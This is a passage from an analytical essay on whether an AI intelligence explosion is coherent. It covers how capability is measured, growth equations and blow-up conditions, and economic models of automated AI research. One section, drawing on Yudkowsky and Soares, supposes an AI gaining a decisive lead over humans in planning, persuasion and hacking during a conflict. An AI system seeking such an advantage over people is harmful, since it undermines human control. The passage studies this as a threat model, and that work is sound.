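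In "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012), Marcus Hutter, who helped invent the universal intelligence formula, asked what an intelligence explosion could mean and distinguished it from a speed explosion. If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, including its inhabitants' thoughts, the inhabitants might not notice. Chalmers replies that they could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up. He agrees that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. For example, a machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years might seem far more intelligent than us, even if a person could have had each of its thoughts. Chalmers suggests distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which of them counts as an increase in intelligence.

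We choose whether to make that stipulation, but an explosion of speed would matter either way. Speed also has a true zero and equal units, so "ten times as fast" has a definite meaning that "ten times as intelligent" lacks.

### Is AI research one ability?

The obvious candidate for G today is the ability to do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, handle different parts of that work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

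A single ability could produce both of these success rates if the second kind of task is harder, so they don't establish that AI research consists of several abilities. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, a success rate of 79% puts a system 1.3 units above a task's difficulty, and 25% puts it 1.1 units below. A 2.4-unit difference in difficulty would therefore account for both results. To show that there are two abilities, we would need two agents that rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of task, or training that improves performance on one kind and leaves the other unchanged.

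OpenAI's figures over time fit a single ability fairly well. Between March and October, agents' success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On the same curve, these are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 units. But the figures group tasks by length, so within each group, agents could have improved much more at one kind of work than another.

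Even if AI research is one ability, uneven success can delay an explosion. Suppose half the work of building a new model is monitoring and half is coding, the tasks agents complete take no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, people still do 48% of the work, so development is about twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would make it 2.7 times as fast, while raising the success rate for coding to 79% would make it 4.8 times as fast. An average score for AI research would hide this difference, because progress depends most on the work the agents do worst. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people "central to AI development", although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

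There is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. After reading METR's investigation of the company, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seems to have crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

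This is good evidence that current systems have enough of G to matter. It supports only part of Chalmers's first premise, because people and AI systems are building the next models together. A system that doubles the speed of a human team may still be unable to build a better successor alone. Whether the acceleration compounds is again a question of proportionality. Calling progress "twice as fast" also requires equal steps on an index to represent equal amounts of overall capability, so a company could cross the threshold on one index and not on another.

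### Would other abilities follow?

The second premise is that H increases with G in the systems that developers build. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question. A machine might become much better at programming without getting better at solving social problems, waging war or making peace. In the training experiments described earlier, practice in one subject improved performance in some others but did little for the rest.

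Weak transfer of this sort would not defeat the argument, because G can track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, instead of H itself. In Chalmers's example, a better designer may be better at designing happy systems even if it is no happier itself. Similarly, an AI researcher that knows no law could collect legal cases, write practice problems and train a successor on them.

So an intelligence explosion is possible even in what Burnham called the contingent world, where abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one individually. If AI systems take over that work, they can improve every ability one by one. All the scores would rise, and a researcher who analysed them would find a large general factor, even though the abilities would have nothing in common except the systems that improved them.

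How fast each ability improved would then depend on what it takes to improve it. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, so an AI researcher could work through millions of practice problems. Kelly points out that thinking alone can't discover how a cell ages, because biologists have to run experiments on living things, many of which take months or years. If medicine is the H we care about, a rapid rise in programming ability might bring only a slow rise in H, because progress would have to wait for these experiments. AI could still help by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once. The capacities most likely to explode together are therefore those that a computer can test quickly, which include much of AI research.

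### Humans and chimpanzees

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence isn't one-dimensional and that progress can meet bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that AI could still gain a decisive lead over humans. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, they point out, yet humans have travelled to the moon and chimpanzees have not. They also see no reason for AI's limits to fall close to the human level, since biological brains have limitations that AI doesn't share.

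The comparison shows that a gap can be decisive even without dominance. People don't dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns, but that doesn't help them decide what happens to the forest. To rank squirrels above people, we would have to give almost all the weight to that one kind of memory. An AI system could likewise be worse than people at some visual puzzles and still be far ahead at planning, persuasion, engineering and hacking. Anyone who gave those four abilities substantial weight would rank it first, and in a conflict its weakness at puzzles might not matter.

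The comparison between chimpanzees and people is a convincing answer to Kelly, because it shows that we can make sense of a large overall advantage without a single scale. It is less convincing as evidence that AI will gain such an advantage. Chimpanzees did not design people, and people got to the moon by building up knowledge and tools over thousands of years, not by designing more intelligent people. The comparison is therefore little help in judging whether each AI system will be able to build a better one.

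## Can capability be said to grow exponentially or without limit?

Suppose a measure of capability, A, starts at 1 and doubles every year. We could instead report its base-2 logarithm, or 1 − 1/A, and the systems would stay in the same order.

| Year | A | log₂ A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

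If a capability measure A grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and 1 − 1/A slows down as it approaches a ceiling of 1. The claims that capability is growing exponentially and that it is levelling off could therefore describe the same systems. To choose between them, we need a reason to treat equal steps on one of these scales as equal amounts of capability. The claim that capability grows without limit depends less on the choice of scale, since it is true of both A and its logarithm, but it is false of 1 − 1/A.

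The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes absolute growth from relative growth. If a quantity grows from 1 to 2 and then to 4, the absolute gain doubles but the relative gain is 100% both times. Comparing absolute gains requires an interval scale, and comparing percentages requires a ratio scale. The ECI is not a ratio scale, so percentage growth in it is meaningless.

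### Reaching infinity by a fixed date

The philosopher Toby Ord looked for growth claims that do not depend on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes AI systems that help to build their successors with the equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and f gives that speed for each level of A. Suppose A starts at 1 and we measure time in years. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 0.69 years. If f(A) = A², the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into one year, so A passes every finite number before the year ends.

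To find out whether this happens for any other f, we add up the time each small step takes. A step of size dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive and this sum is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Some growth is faster than exponential but does not meet it. For example, if f(A) = A ln A and A starts at 2, the first three doublings take 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 years. Each doubling is shorter than the one before, but their total time grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

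We can now see what happens if we record the natural logarithm of A instead:

| f(A) | Growth of A | Growth of ln A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | Straight line |
| A ln A | Faster than exponential | Exponential |
| A² (starting at 1) | Infinite after one year | Infinite after one year |

Taking the logarithm of a capability measure changes whether its growth counts as exponential, but not whether or when it reaches infinity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If capability reaches infinity by a given date on one measure, it also does so on any similar measure. A measure A is similar to ln A, and a chess player's strength is similar to their Elo rating, which is its logarithm. But A is not similar to 1 − 1/A, which stays below 1 however large A becomes.

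For example, Thorstad describes a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. On a logarithmic scale, the doubling and the thousandfold increase would become additions of fixed amounts, but the value would still become infinite at 18 months.

This result applies to the claim that capability will become infinite, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that. Researchers expect growth to follow such a curve for a while and then slow down. Over any finite stretch, though, we can turn one steadily rising curve into any other by relabelling the scale. Ord also warns that measurements over a finite period can't show whether growth will meet the blow-up condition. A measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on never reaches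 infinity. Nor can any measure reach infinity in finite time if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time.

Claims about time hold on any scale of capability. Suppose AI researchers produce the same series of systems ten times as fast as human researchers would have. A decade of progress then takes a year, whether we measure it by A, by its logarithm or by rank. Ord uses this case to show that AI research could become dangerously fast without any unusual growth curve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, similarly define an explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition doesn't need a unit of capability, but to apply it we have to estimate which systems people would have built without the extra help from AI.

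### When a measure becomes infinite and nothing dramatic happens

Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Ord points out that this measure can grow without limit while reliability, the percentage of attempts that succeed, rises to 100%.

To put invented numbers on his example, suppose a system fails at random moments, on average once every m hours. Its chance of getting through a one-hour task without failing is e^(−1/m). Suppose also that m = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time in years:

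| Time (years) | Mean time between failures | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 hours | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 hours | 99% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |

The middle column meets the blow-up condition, so a plot of that column alone would show explosive growth. In the last column, the same system's success rate rises smoothly and stops at 100%, when the system no longer makes mistakes.

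Ord compares this to an episode in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of black holes whose mathematics broke down at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates caused this. But the breakdown at the centre of a black hole remains whatever coordinates they use.

METR's time horizon resembles a mean time between failures, so it could also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. A system with an infinite horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Similarly, a pocket calculator almost never makes a mistake in arithmetic, but that doesn't show it is good at anything else.

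### Counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence

Economists who model an intelligence explosion often avoid the problem of scale by tracking how efficiently AI uses computing power. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

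These models usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If A is the efficiency of AI and C is a fixed stock of computing power, then the labour supplied by AI researchers is C × A. Substituting C × A for L raises the exponent of A to 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, this exponent is above 1 and A reaches infinity in finite time.

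*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several kinds of research and the wider economy. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Chan and colleagues use the one-sector version. From earlier estimates of λ and β, they calculate that each doubling of A would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. If the doublings continued in this way forever, A would become infinite at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equations break down in this limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

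Efficiency has a better unit than intelligence, because we can measure it by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. We can also convert computing power into a number of workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day. That would be enough to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, if the models were as good as human experts and needed no more computing power to run than today's.

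A model of accelerating progress can include capability without a justified scale for it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which more efficient training raises a model's ECI, a higher ECI increases research effort, and research makes training more efficient. On their figures, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those points have to at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point. If the ECI were renumbered so that the same improvement added nine points, each point would have to increase research effort by less, but the condition would be the same. The capability scale cancels out because training efficiency and research effort have their own units.

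Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase in productivity has been at most about 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period when the best Claude models gained 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is increasing, so their estimate is weak evidence about how much the next models will raise productivity.

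### What efficiency leaves out

A model of efficiency describes how many AI researchers a company can run, not how intelligent they are. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards the efficiency models as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in these models enough weak researchers equal one strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited efficiency raises research output only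 about sixfold on his main assumptions, because people still have to do the other half. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold.

In Tadepalli's model, AI's share of the tasks follows a curve like 1 − 1/A, which always stays below 100%. An explosion is still possible, because it depends on how fast the human share shrinks. When AI's share rises from 99% to 99.9%, it appears to be levelling off, but people have only a tenth as much left to do, and the limit on research output rises enormously.

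Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. When he varied his assumptions across the range of published evidence, both improved fast enough in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

Chan and colleagues intend A to represent the overall quality of AI software, including its efficiency and capability, but they say it is unclear how much each should count. Existing estimates mostly measure the efficiency of training a model, while the number of AI researchers depends directly on the efficiency of running one. So the economic models have a sound unit for one part of AI progress, but describing all of it still requires weights.

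### Thirty-three million times more intelligent?

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly. He adds that it would be absurd if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent.

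When progress in chess and Go is called "linear", it is linear in Elo, which Ord points out is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and these odds are one. But we have no reason to prefer either scale, so the chess and Go results don't support either side's claim about how fast intelligence grows.

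Weather forecasts are harder to dismiss in this way, because forecasters can state their errors in degrees, which are not a logarithm of something more basic. But an error can't fall below zero, so accuracy can't grow exponentially for long if we measure it by how far the error has fallen, though it could if we measure it by the reciprocal of the error.

Linear gains in a capability score would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 100 points to the score, and every 100 points doubles the amount of research AI can do. Each doubling of computing power then adds the same number of points but doubles research output. To judge whether an explosion is possible, we need to know how much research output increases with each point, which we can't learn from the spacing of the points alone.

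Two of Thorstad's points still hold. People who predict that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than humans have to say what they are measuring, and why a thousandfold increase in it would give AI the powers they describe. The transistor count shows that an exponential curve is easy to find if we don't ask for this explanation. He also argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and this argument doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept up the pace of progress only by spending far more. The economic models include this effect as β, so the disagreement is about how large it is.

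Extrapolation can mislead even when a measure has good units. Thorstad recalls that in 1960 researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Population is a count of people, so the scale did not cause the error. Growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

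### Limits on a test, an ability and a total

A limit on a measure isn't necessarily a limit on the ability it measures, because a model with full marks on a test can still get better at harder questions. An ability can also have a limit when its measure has none. For example, mean time between failures has no maximum, but a system that never fails can't become more reliable.

Some abilities have limits. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, and measuring skill on a different scale doesn't make a better player possible. Ord lists several limits that AI might meet. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game in which its opponent had the advantage from the start, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. AI could also stop improving much earlier because of the kind of chips or algorithms it uses, or because nobody has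 the right training data. We can describe these limits without a scale by naming tasks that no system of a given kind will ever do.

A weighted total has different limits from the abilities in it. Suppose coding and medicine scores both have meaningful units, and an AI system's coding score doubles every year while its medicine score stays at 10.

| Year | Coding | Medicine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lower score |
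|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 | 320 | 10 | 165 | 57 | 19 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10 | 5,125 | 320 | 20 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean rises without limit, even though medicine does not improve. Giving medicine 99% of the weight only delays this, since the weighted average still passes 100 in the tenth year. The geometric mean also has no limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 20, and the lower of the two scores stays the same. Whether general capability "grows without limit" in this example depends on how we combine the two scores.

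Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term, along with other work that computers can check. Ord adds that performance may level off where there are no checkable answers. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in medicine too. An average dominated by coding would rise steeply whether or not medicine benefited, so we would have to look at results in medicine to find out.
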